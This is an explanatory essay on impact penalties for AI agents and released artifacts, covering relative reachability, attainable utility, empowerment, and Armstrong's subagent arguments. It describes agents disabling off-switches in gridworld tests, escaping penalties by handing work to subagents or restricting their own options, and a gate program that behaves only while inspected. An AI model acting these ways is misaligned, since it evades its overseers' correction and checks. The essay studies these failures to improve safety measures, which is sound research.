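With the baseline settled, the designer still needs a deviation measure. The designer could add up the physical differences between the two worlds, but Lindner and colleagues illustrate a problem with this. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for its rate of production. Several reactions make the product, each with different waste, and the AI is penalized for the mass of waste it releases compared with an idle plant. The penalty per tonne is the same for harmless waste, such as oxygen, as for toxic waste. Suppose one reaction gives off ten tonnes of oxygen and an equally productive one gives off four tonnes of poison. The AI will choose the poison. Adjusting the penalty weight doesn't help, since a high weight keeps the plant shut and a low one leaves the AI free to release the poison. An impact penalty would also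 discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Alexander Turner, who led the work on AUP and wrote online as TurnTrout, argued that an impact is a change in somebody's ability to get what they want, and so should not be defined by comparing states of the world. Losing your keys or your sight changes very little of the physical world, but it matters a great deal to you because it changes what you can do. RR and AUP both measure abilities, but the abilities are the agent's.

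### From unreachability to attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues begin with a number for how easily an agent could bring about a given state. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. With a discount γ of 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The crudest deviation measure, unreachability, considers only the way back to the baseline b:

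d_UR(s, b) = 1 − R(s; b)

Unreachability takes its maximum value of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Box, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 50, and each step subtracts 1. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right and could later push it back, but it would then be standing on the other side of the box, so it still couldn't restore the exact starting state. Because unreachability is 1 on both paths, the agent took the shorter one and scored 0, whichever baseline the researchers used.

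Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d_RR(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state where the box is elsewhere. Pushing it to the right rules out far fewer states. Agents with RR or AUP took the longer path and scored close to 1.

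AUP replaces the states with goals. If V_i(s) is the most reward that an agent in state s could expect from pursuing goal i, and there are n goals, then

d_AUP(s, b) = (1/n) · Σ_i |V_i(b) − V_i(s)|

This form averages the differences. In their original version, Turner and colleagues add them up and divide the sum by the agent's total ability to achieve the goals if it does nothing, so that the units of reward don't matter.

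Krakovna and colleagues showed that RR and AUP are both cases of one value-difference form:

d_VD(s, b) = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(b) − V_x(s))

In this formula, x runs over the things worth being able to do, w_x is the weight of each, and f determines which differences count. RR uses states for x, and its f counts losses and ignores gains. AUP uses goals for x, and its f counts the size of both losses and gains. The choices of x and f are independent, so a designer can also build an AUP that counts only losses.

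### Why agents pay for gains as well as losses

Turner and colleagues count gains in an agent's ability as well as losses, although people usually want an agent to get better at its job, because they want agents to accept correction. Suppose an agent predicts that someone will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can't achieve any goal, so disabling the switch leaves it far more able to achieve goals than doing nothing would. A measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize this.

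They tested the idea in a gridworld called Correction, in which the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. The agent can't reach its goal in two steps, so the best behaviour is to leave the switch alone and fail the task. AUP agents did so, but RR agents and agents with a version of AUP that counted only losses disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference with the inaction baseline. They also noted that penalising every change can hinder desirable ones.

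Even the version that counts all change has to cover enough future steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it has a value of 249, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. If the designer instead simulates the agent continuing to do nothing, the agent is switched off in the simulation and the penalty is close to 250.

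Presumably, the reason for counting gains mostly disappears when the artifact is a wall, because a wall can't resist demolition. It still applies to artifacts that choose actions, such as a trading program, and to anyone who gains control through an artifact. If one company operates a gate in the barrier, the other residents may have good reason to worry about its new power over the river. A designer could use a different f for each, counting only losses for the residents but both gains and losses for the company.

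### AUP in a larger world

The early tests used worlds with a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which don't affect the agent's reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the world had developed naturally, which is close to a no-release baseline.

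The agent had a single auxiliary goal, which nobody had designed to protect the green cells. It first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The researchers then compared the agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
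|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These were strong results for 2020, though the researchers tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. They also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. This prevented side effects well in the three tasks without random spawning. In the fourth, where spawning changed the world without the agent, the starting-state baseline failed again, and the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

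A later SafeLife study, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), explains that the game's scoring averages the state of the world over a number of steps after the episode ends, because a disturbance can keep growing long after the agent stops. This makes the scoring particularly well suited to artifacts. AUP is still in use, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies it to the oversight of AI systems.

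### When the agent has left

The future-task reward that Krakovna and colleagues tested in 2020 assumes that the agent may have other tasks to do later in the same environment, but a designer who never returns will have no later tasks to give it.

Suppose an AI designs the flood barrier and then moves on to design bridges in another country, and all its auxiliary goals are about bridges. It can achieve them equally well whether the plain floods, stays dry or fills with houses. Every difference V_i(b) − V_i(s) is close to zero, and so is the penalty, whatever the barrier does. This may give an agent a reason to hand its work over to a device.

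AUP does no better if the AI shuts down after the release. The AI's ability to achieve every goal then falls to zero, which AUP penalizes as a large impact. Turner and colleagues saw this in their gridworlds, where reaching the goal ended the episode and an agent with a penalty weight above 1 never finished its task. A departing designer would receive the same penalty for a harmless barrier as for a disastrous one, so the penalty couldn't help it choose between them.

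The obvious replacement is the abilities of the people the artifact affects. This is an inference, but some recent work on agents takes the same approach for other reasons. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure what humans are capable of. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* first limits harm to the recipient and lets the system pursue its own objective only within that limit.

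A three-state version of the plain shows how RR works after this change. In the first state, the plain is a meadow with its original 100 households. In the second, the barrier stands, and in the third, a town has grown up behind it. The residents can build the barrier, remove it or settle the town in one step each, but relocating the town takes them five steps. The discount is 0.9 per step, and the baseline is the meadow.

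| Present state | Reachability of the meadow | Of the barrier | Of the barrier with town | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Removable barrier | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.033 |
| Removable barrier with town | 0.53 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Permanent barrier | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Permanent barrier with town | 0 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.44 |

When the designer releases a removable barrier, only the meadow becomes harder to reach, by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which averages 0.033 over the three states. Once the town exists, the residents need six steps to get back to the meadow and five to get back to the barrier alone. The losses are then 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 and 0.9 − 0.59 = 0.31, which average 0.26 over the three states. The impact is now almost eight times as large, although nobody has altered the barrier. Much of the advantage of making the barrier removable therefore disappears as people move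 in, and a designer who measured the impact only on the day of release would wrongly conclude that removability had solved nearly the whole problem.

The figures also depend on how the designer lists the states. If the list distinguished ten kinds of town instead of one, there would be twelve states. A permanent barrier would still rule out only the meadow, so its RR at release would fall from 0.33 to 1/12, or 0.083, even though the barrier and the river would be the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than others. For an artifact, someone has to set those weights before release.

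Measuring the residents' abilities still leaves out everyone else. If the barrier held back silt that farmers far downstream need, neither the designer nor the residents would lose any options, so the score wouldn't reflect the harm. The designer has to find out how far the effects travel before deciding whose abilities to include.

### Measuring what people can do

Some researchers use empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between the person's actions and the future state, or how much you can learn about one from knowing the other. If two people are locked in separate rooms and only one has a key, that person has more empowerment, even if they never use the key. An AI can increase someone's empowerment without knowing what they want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this idea to train a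 coding assistant that fills in the predictable text and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer.

Helping one person in this way can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in small gridworlds with boxes that could block the way. They trained the assistant to help the user and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under an assistant that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of cases across 400 random layouts, in four groups of 100, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

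Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The bystander lost empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts when this assistant tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, and in 27 per cent when it maximized the user's empowerment instead. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it, whereas the empowerment-maximizing assistant already expected the bystander to move at random.

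Yang and colleagues also point out that RR and AUP can miss a harm in which a state remains reachable but the person loses all influence over whether it comes about. Suppose an automatic gate in the barrier opens and closes as often as the residents used to open and close a hand-operated one. The river still passes through the same states, but the residents no longer decide when. Their empowerment falls, but a measure based only on which states remain reachable shows no loss.

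Empowerment has flaws too. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can stay the same when one option replaces another, as when an agent destroys a vase but makes some other state reachable. If the barrier ruined the fishing but created a good place for a promenade, the residents might have as much influence over the future as before, and a penalty for lost empowerment wouldn't count the loss of the fishing. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the available actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which uses empowerment to measure AI agents, warns that maximizing it directly can encourage gaming of the metric and recommends separate safety checks.

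Heitzig and Potham instead measure a person's power by the goals that person could achieve. They had published a first version of the idea as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For each possible goal g, they estimate C_g, the discounted probability that the person attains it, given a model of how people behave. The person's power, in bits, is then

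I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

Someone who can choose with certainty between two goals has 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose between eight has 3 bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so one reliable option counts for more than two unreliable ones with the same total probability. The authors favour ζ = 2.

This formula gives different answers from RR on the three-state plain. If the possible goals are the three states and the residents act as one person who takes the fastest route to each goal, they have 1.30 bits of power with the meadow and 1.39 with the removable barrier. The removable barrier incurs a slight penalty under RR but is a gain under this measure, because both of the other states are only one step away from it. With the town in place, their power falls to 0.71 bits. A permanent barrier leaves them 0.86 bits without a town and 0.43 with one.

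The two formulas therefore rank a permanent barrier and a removable one with a town behind it in opposite order, although both measure options and use the same facts. RR gives the permanent barrier the higher penalty, 0.33 against 0.26, because that barrier makes the meadow completely unreachable. Heitzig and Potham's formula ranks the barrier with the town as worse, because removing the town is possible but slow, and squaring the probabilities makes slow options count for very little.

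### Adding people together

The barrier makes some things harder and others easier, so the designer also needs a rule for combining gains and losses. Suppose the ability to fish on the open plain is 1.0 and the ability to live there safely is 0.4. With the barrier, the ability to fish falls to 0.3 and the ability to live there safely rises to 0.9.

| Rule | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Count all change, as AUP does | (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.6 |
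| Count losses only, as RR does | (0.7 + 0) / 2 | 0.35 |
| Let gains cancel losses | (0.7 − 0.5) / 2 | 0.1 |
| Compare only the lowest ability in each world | 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 |

Counting all change penalizes the barrier for the safety it was built to provide. A weaker barrier that raised safe living to only 0.6 would get a lower penalty, (0.7 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.45, although it would be no better for fishing. Counting only losses gives both barriers the same penalty, 0.35.

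Letting gains cancel losses seems fair when the same people fish and live on the plain, but when they are different people, it lets a benefit to one household make up for harm to another. The result also depends on the weights. If fishing has less than five-twelfths of the total weight, the barrier becomes a net benefit.

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) studied rules like these in a setting that resembles an artifact's release. In their main model, one agent finishes its task and leaves, and then other agents act in the world it left behind. The first agent receives an extra reward based on how well the others can expect to do. The researchers call the weight on each agent's reward a caring coefficient.

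In one example, several agents each want to play with a doll, and the first to play with it has to decide where to leave it. If it maximizes the others' average result, it puts the doll close to most of them. If it maximizes the worst result among them, it puts the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it counts only losses compared with the starting state, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make things worse for someone.

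An agent that gives another agent a small weight can help it while losing little itself. In another of their gridworlds, two agents worked at the same time and needed the same key. When the first agent gave the second no weight, it left with the key, and the second scored −123. With any weight between about 0.011 and 1, the first agent gave up one point to return the key, which raised the second agent's score to −33. But a large weight on one agent can hurt another. When the first agent gave an agent with a garden ten times as much weight as itself, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

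Yang and colleagues ran into the same conflict when they trained their assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had reduced it, and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned much less reward, and the researchers found no ground truth for how much weight to give each person. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, so equal weights may not treat the agents equally.

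Heitzig and Potham deliberately give the most weight to the people with the least power. If I_h is the power of person h, the power of a whole population is

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. They proved that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to k other people who started with 1 bit each can make up for it, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, this protects the person against the gains of only one other. With ξ at 11, it protects them against the gains of 2,047 others, which is more than the number of households on the plain in year 40. One family that lost its only alternative could then outweigh everyone who benefited from the barrier. The authors acknowledge that this aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a way of giving each person some minimal rights.

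### People who arrive later

These rules assume that the designer knows who the people are, which is hard to know because the barrier changes who lives on the plain. If the designer counts only the 100 households present at release, the calculation leaves out everyone who moves in later. If the designer counts whoever lives there in each world, the comparison is between 2,000 households and 150, and any total will rise because more people are present. A sounder method would compare each household's life in both worlds. For the 1,850 households that the barrier attracts, the baseline would be their life wherever they would otherwise have lived.

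*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a similar comparison for a person who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = what the person could have attained alone − what they can expect to attain after the advice

The paper judges both terms by the goals the person had at the start. Otherwise, an adviser could reduce the measured harm by persuading people to want whatever they ended up with. An artifact can change people's goals too. After forty years behind the barrier, most residents may no longer care about fishing, so a survey then would show little loss. But using people's original goals doesn't work for children born in the new town, who had no goals before the release and might not have existed without it. Heitzig and Potham expect their own measure to raise such questions of population ethics when applied on a large scale.

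People can also be wrong about their options. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, the researcher John Wentworth points out that an AI told to preserve what people believe they can attain has a reason to deceive them. The barrier's builder could similarly tell the residents that the plain will never flood again. They would feel safer, but the chance of a flood would still be 0.01 a year. Heitzig and Potham instead measure what people can actually attain, but they warn that their AI might still give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped everyone achieve more goals.

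*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants, defines disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities, because a person can end up with a distorted view of reality or act against their own values while their abilities remain intact. A family on the plain might have enough money to move away but stay because a flood-warning app wrongly shows their street as safe. They have as many options as before, so a measure of options would record no harm from the app, even when their house floods.

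## Why handing the work to a device can escape the penalty

In February 2020, Stuart Armstrong wrote a series of blog posts about what happens to an impact penalty when an agent can build a second machine, which he called a subagent, and leave the work to it. He was writing about AI systems, but an agent that builds a machine and then stops acting is in much the same position as a designer who has released an artifact. The posts are therefore the closest thing to a theory of how impact measures treat artifacts. They contain worked examples and short proofs, but no experiments with trained agents.

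### An agent that stops acting

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) uses a gridworld with a blue button and a red button. A robot earns its reward when any robot, itself included, reaches the blue button. The penalty is a version of AUP with a single auxiliary goal, getting a robot onto the red button. The robot is penalized when its ability to achieve that goal differs from what it would be in the baseline world. It starts eight squares from the red button. It can reach the blue button by a short corridor that passes close to the red button or by a long, winding one that stays well away from it. It can also assemble a second robot from three pieces lying beside it.

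With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot assembles the second machine, starts it, and then does nothing for ever. Assembling it incurs no penalty, because at every stage the robot can still reach the red button fastest by walking there itself. After that, the robot's actual action and its baseline action are both "do nothing", so the two worlds are identical and the penalty is zero, whatever the second machine does. As Armstrong pointed out in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, this defeats every impact measure that uses this baseline, because a world never deviates from itself.

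After release, an artifact's designer does nothing for ever, which is a strange strategy for an AI agent. With the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the penalty therefore covered only the flood barrier's opening day.

The weakest part of Armstrong's argument was the building stage. *In theory* treats construction as a single action, to separate the impact of having the machine from the impact of making it, and shows that this action need not incur a penalty. In practice, an agent builds in many steps, and any of them might trigger the penalty. Armstrong could only argue that nobody had proved evasion impossible and that a very capable agent would probably find a way. This gap matters less for artifacts, because the score already treats the release as one event.

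### Whose abilities the penalty refers to

The plain inaction baseline is harder to escape. It compares the actual world with one in which the robot never built anything, so the second machine's effects remain as differences between the two. Whether the robot is penalized for them depends on what the deviation measure refers to.

RR and AUP are indexical because they depend on the agent's own abilities. A non-indexical measure depends on the state of the world, regardless of who caused it. Armstrong's example is "twenty billion questions", a proposal from his earlier work with Levinstein. The AI estimates a huge number of facts about the world and is penalized for any that differ from what they would otherwise have been. Naiff and Goel suggest facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange.

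His results, by type of measure, were these:

| What the measure limits | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the state of the world (non-indexical) | Fails | Holds |
| The agent's loss of power (indexical) | Fails | Holds |
| The agent's gain of power (indexical) | Fails | Mostly fails |

A non-indexical measure, meaning one that does not refer to the agent, still works when the agent hands the task to a device. For example, the Shanghai closing price changes by the same amount whether the agent trades the shares itself or builds a machine to do it.

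Limits on losing power hold because an agent and its machine together can do at least as much as the agent can alone. If the penalty keeps the agent's own ability from falling below some level, their joint ability can't fall below that level either. In one version of the gridworld, the second machine has no legs, and the robot can make it mobile only by giving up its own mobility. The robot can then no longer reach the red button, so its ability drops to zero and it incurs the penalty. It avoids the penalty only if the machine still obeys orders, because it can then send the machine to the button and so has lost no ability.

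Limits on gaining power fail because the penalty depends on where the robot is, not on where its machine is. Suppose the discount is 0.9 per step. From eight squares away, the robot's ability to reach the red button is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If the robot walks down the short corridor and passes one square from the button, its ability rises to 0.9 and it incurs a penalty for the increase of 0.47. If its machine goes down the corridor instead, the robot is still eight squares away, so its ability stays at 0.43 and it incurs no penalty.

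The robot escapes the penalty only if it can't steer the machine. If it could tell the machine to go south and the machine obeyed, the red button would be one step away again, and the robot would be penalized as though it were standing there itself. Building the machine can even be the option with the lowest penalty. When Armstrong removed a one-way door near the blue button, the robot was penalized on either route, but it could still avoid the penalty by staying at home and letting the machine go.

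An agent under AUP has to keep its power from rising or falling. Armstrong compares this to someone who must carry little cash but stay able to get more, so they spend the cash but keep a bank card. He concluded that subagents do more damage to AUP than to RR, because AUP was meant to limit the agent's power, while RR was meant to ensure the agent kept enough power to reach many states.

Naiff and Goel are less reassuring about RR. Subagents don't break it directly, but they let the agent gain power, and a powerful enough agent can do great damage and still be able to reach every state it could reach before.

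### From "do not become able to" to "do not do"

Limits on gaining power still have some effect. Suppose the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, so that the second machine has to step on it. The robot can then get the button pressed just by waiting. Its ability to do so rises towards 1 as the machine approaches, and it is penalised for a difference of up to 0.57. To avoid this, the robot has to build a machine that keeps off the button, although the machine may still stand right next to it. The penalty was meant to stop the robot from becoming able to press the button, but it only stops the machine from pressing it.

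Armstrong also tried a version in which the auxiliary goal counts only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The second machine can cross the button and pause there for one extra turn, which cancels the effect. The robot would be penalized for crossing the button itself, even if it planned to pause in the same way. Its ability is defined as what it could achieve by pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible, and a robot doing that would never take the extra turn. A pre-programmed machine can therefore offset an effect for which its builder would be penalized.

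The weaker rule leaves a gap for artifacts, because much of a device's danger lies in things it could do but probably won't. Suppose the barrier has a movable gate that would flood a village upstream if someone held it shut during a storm. A rule against gaining that ability would penalize the designer for building such a gate at all. A rule against flooding the village penalizes the designer only in proportion to the forecast chance of a flood, which might be one in ten thousand a year. The penalty would then be small, even though anyone who later took over the controls could still flood the village.

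### Why the machine can be a boulder

An obvious repair is to add the second machine's abilities to the builder's. Armstrong doubted that anyone could do this in general, because it requires a way to recognize a subagent and to say what it could have done. The second machine might be a robot that can only move in a straight line, or even a boulder that the builder has set rolling. If the boulder rolls past the red button, it makes little sense to ask what would have happened had it decided to turn south. The question makes no more sense for the robot, because its program fixes its path just as momentum fixes the boulder's.

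A commenter on Armstrong's post compared this to a couple whose son breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including the son's age, and the commenter suspected that a robust impact measure would need some of the same complexity. Alexander Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction in impact measurement. Turner's view seems easier to defend for artifacts, because the no-release comparison covers everything that would not have happened without the artifact. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide whether a barrier with a computerized gate is an agent or a lump of concrete.

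Work on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, instead requires an agent to pass its constraints on to any subagents it builds. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to humans, keep its off-switch usable, tell the truth, have a low impact (measured with an extension of AUP), and do its task. Any agent it creates inherits all five. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines a goal as recursively corrigible if the agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Hudson assumes that the actions that create agents without such goals are already known.

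These remedies suit an AI that writes or trains another AI, but a boulder or a wall has no objectives in which to put the constraints. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent could also persuade a human to do the work instead of a machine. An AI that published plans for flood barriers would rely on builders all over the world, who would not have inherited its limits.

### Charging the builder in advance

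Victoria Krakovna replied to Armstrong in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. She argued that the problem came from delayed effects, which a stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts misses whether or not anyone builds a subagent. With rollouts, the builder can be penalized, at the time it builds the subagent, for whatever the subagent does in the simulated future.

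The builder is still penalized only if the machine does something that affects an auxiliary goal. In the earlier gridworld under discussion, a robot could reach the red button only by first gaining the power to teleport. The auxiliary goal counted only if the original robot pressed the button, and the second machine never went there. Krakovna suggested choosing better goals, such as reaching any state other than the one just before the machine existed. If nothing happens in the world without the machine, that goal stays unmet. With the machine, the world changes at least once, so the builder is penalized. The evaluator needs to know only what the world was like beforehand, not what counts as a subagent. This also works well for the boulder problem, because a boulder changes the state of the world too.

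Armstrong objected that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into a plain inaction baseline that begins when the agent builds the machine, so the results for that baseline apply, including its failure to limit power. He added that even if the second machine doesn't press the red button, it may learn to teleport. He also pointed out that the penalty for building the machine doesn't have to be zero, only lower than the penalty for every other way of getting the task done, and that a clever machine can limit its effects on the auxiliary goals more precisely than most ordinary actions can.

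Krakovna agreed that the comparison with other options matters, and added a reason why building a device might incur a lower penalty. On a winding road, a stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize a driving agent every time it turns the wheel, because letting go would cause a crash. If the agent builds a machine to drive the car, its penalty is measured against a single baseline from then on.

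The next day, Armstrong raised a further objection in *(In)action rollouts*. A rollout simulates the builder following an assumed course of action. If the builder actually does something else, a machine that can tell the difference could behave harmlessly in the simulation and freely in reality. Krakovna doubted that a machine could keep every comparison equal unless it did nothing. In the illustrated post a few days later, Armstrong accepted that the trick fails when the builder actually follows the assumed course of action, because the machine then has no difference to detect.

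This objection is much weaker for an artifact, because the rollout assumes that the designer does nothing after release, and a designer who has gone does nothing. The objection applies again if the forecast assumes help that won't arrive. Suppose an evaluator simulates the barrier with a crew that clears the gate after every storm, but the crew leaves with the designer. The simulated gate keeps working while the real one silts up and jams. The forecast can be wrong by accident, but a designer might also make it wrong deliberately, by writing a gate program that detects an inspection and keeps the water within the limits only while the inspectors are there.

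### Closing off choices in advance

Near the end of the illustrated post, Armstrong described subagents as one case of a more general fault. When a penalty depends on what an agent could do later, the agent can escape it by restricting its own future actions. In July 2020 he linked this fault to time inconsistency. An agent is time-inconsistent if it will later want to act differently from how it now wants its later self to act. Such an agent may accept a loss to restrict its future choices, and Armstrong showed that impact penalties can make an agent do this.

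In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a robot starts seven squares from the red button. If the button is worth p to the auxiliary goal, the robot's penalty for standing n squares away is

penalty = p · |γ⁷ − γⁿ|

With p at 1 and the discount γ at 0.9, standing three squares from the red button incurs a penalty of 0.73 − 0.48 = 0.25. If the robot could first make itself unable to reach the button in fewer than seven turns, perhaps by disabling its ability to turn in that direction for a while, it could stand on the same square without penalty. It therefore has a reason to disable itself if the penalty for doing so is small enough.

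The penalty depends on what the robot could do, so the robot can avoid it by ruling out choices it would never have made, such as going to the red button. Building a machine that it can't control has the same effect. People, by contrast, usually bind themselves because they expect to be tempted, as when someone gives a friend their cigarettes.

After a single irrevocable release, the designer has no later choices to disagree with, so there is no time inconsistency in the strict sense. But the designer still has an incentive to close off options, and this affects the design. Compare a barrier whose designer can open the gate by remote control with one whose gate follows a fixed program that nobody can change. Suppose the two gates would always move in the same way in practice. A penalty on the designer's gain of power applies to the remote control, so the design that nobody can correct scores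 better. The designer therefore has a reason to remove the remote control, and might even spend resources to weld the control box shut.

If the penalty instead covers the options that residents lose, it is larger for the welded box whenever the residents could have used the control or asked someone to use it. A penalty based on the state of the world is the same for both barriers as long as their gates move alike. It is smaller for the remote control if the forecast includes a year in which the program would fail and somebody would step in.

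Regular updates bring time inconsistency back. A company that revises a route-finding program every year will act on it again, and an indexical penalty could give the company a reason to prevent next year's engineers from changing this year's version. Armstrong traced the inconsistency to the measure's assumption that the agent makes the best possible choices for each auxiliary goal, not to any particular baseline. A measure of the state of the world does not include this assumption, so it largely avoids the problem.

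### Rules for a designer who leaves

These results suggest some rules for artifacts, though extending them from agents to artifacts is an inference. One rule is to apply the whole penalty at release, because a designer who does nothing afterwards may incur no later penalty. The score on opening day therefore has to include the 5 units that the barrier adds to the plain's expected loss in year 40, along with the differences for all the other years.

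Another option is to simulate the artifact as it will actually behave, with only the maintenance it will get. This is fairly simple for a wall but can be impossible for a program. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break its safety rules. The proof also seems to cover programs released as artifacts. Nayebi also showed that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so an evaluator could vouch for a gate program over a stated period, but not indefinitely.

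The penalty should also depend on the state of the world, or on the options of the people who live with the artifact, rather than on the designer's abilities. Existing methods might need only a modest change to do this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* generalizes AUP by replacing the agent's estimates of what it could achieve with arbitrary scoring functions. If those functions scored the state of the river and the plain, the measure would no longer be defined relative to the agent.

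Someone still has to choose what the penalty measures. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that discovers it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact means the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would count as trivial by comparison.

Measuring other people's options avoids that absurdity, but it can bring back a form of the weakness that Armstrong found, because options also depend on what somebody could do. He describes an extreme subagent that promises to obey its builder in circumstances that will never arise. The builder formally keeps all its power but will never use it. A barrier could come with a similar promise to its residents, such as a clause that requires the operator to demolish it if every household signs a request. If the evaluator assumes that the residents all act together, the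 barrier counts as taking away very little, because they can get their meadow back whenever they like. But by year 40 the request would need 2,000 signatures, and a single refusal would keep the barrier standing.

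## Following effects down long causal chains

A penalty applied at release can include the flood barrier's later harm only if the designer has simulated the chain of events in advance. The result depends heavily on how far ahead the simulation runs and what it assumes will keep working.

### How rollouts catch delayed effects

Like the vase dropped from a tall building, the barrier does its damage after a delay, so the designer simulates the world with it and the world without it. The two simulations produce two series of yearly flood losses. With the barrier, the plain gains 47.5 households a year, and each household has a 0.01 chance of flooding. Without it, the plain gains 1.25 households a year, and each has a 0.1 chance. The difference in expected loss in year t is

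0.01 · (100 + 47.5t) − 0.1 · (100 + 1.25t) = −9 + 0.35t

A negative result means that the barrier reduces losses that year. The designer then has to turn the whole series into a single number.

Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single moment. Their planning agents simulated doing nothing until step 9, which was far enough ahead for the AUP agent to pass the off-switch test. A model-free version, which therefore had no rollouts, disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. The exact length of the rollout didn't matter as long as it covered the relevant events.

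That condition is easy to meet in a game where the switch matters within two steps. For the barrier, a check in year 9 shows a loss 5.85 lower than without it, but a check in year 40 shows a loss 5 higher. A single check can also miss an effect that has already ended. If a dam's reservoir took eight years to fill and left farmers downstream short of water until then, a check in year 9 would find the river flowing normally.

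Krakovna and colleagues instead include every future step, with less weight on later ones. If V_x(s) is the value of state s for some goal x, they replace it with a rollout value:

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V_x(s_k)

Here s_k is the state after k further steps in which the agent does nothing, and k runs from 0 upwards without limit. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average over the future. A program can calculate it one step at a time:

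RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · V_x(s) + γ · RV_x(I(s))

where I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. The paper prints this formula with 1 − γ multiplying both terms, which conflicts with its own sum. In a world that never changes and always has a value of 1, the rollout value should be 1, but with γ at 0.9 the printed formula gives 0.11.

The recursive formula also assumes that each state has only one possible successor, which is why Krakovna and colleagues couldn't use it in their off-switch test. Each state of a river has many possible successors, so the designer of a barrier would have to average over them.

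Averaging over time before comparing the two worlds lets early gains cancel later losses. With γ at 0.95, the barrier's weighted average is −2.35, a net gain, so a measure that counts only losses gives it no penalty. If the designer applies the same measure to each year separately and then averages the results, the harmful years from 26 onwards produce a penalty of 1.78. Measuring each year separately seems fairer, because the families who save money in year 5 may not be the ones who lose it in year 60.

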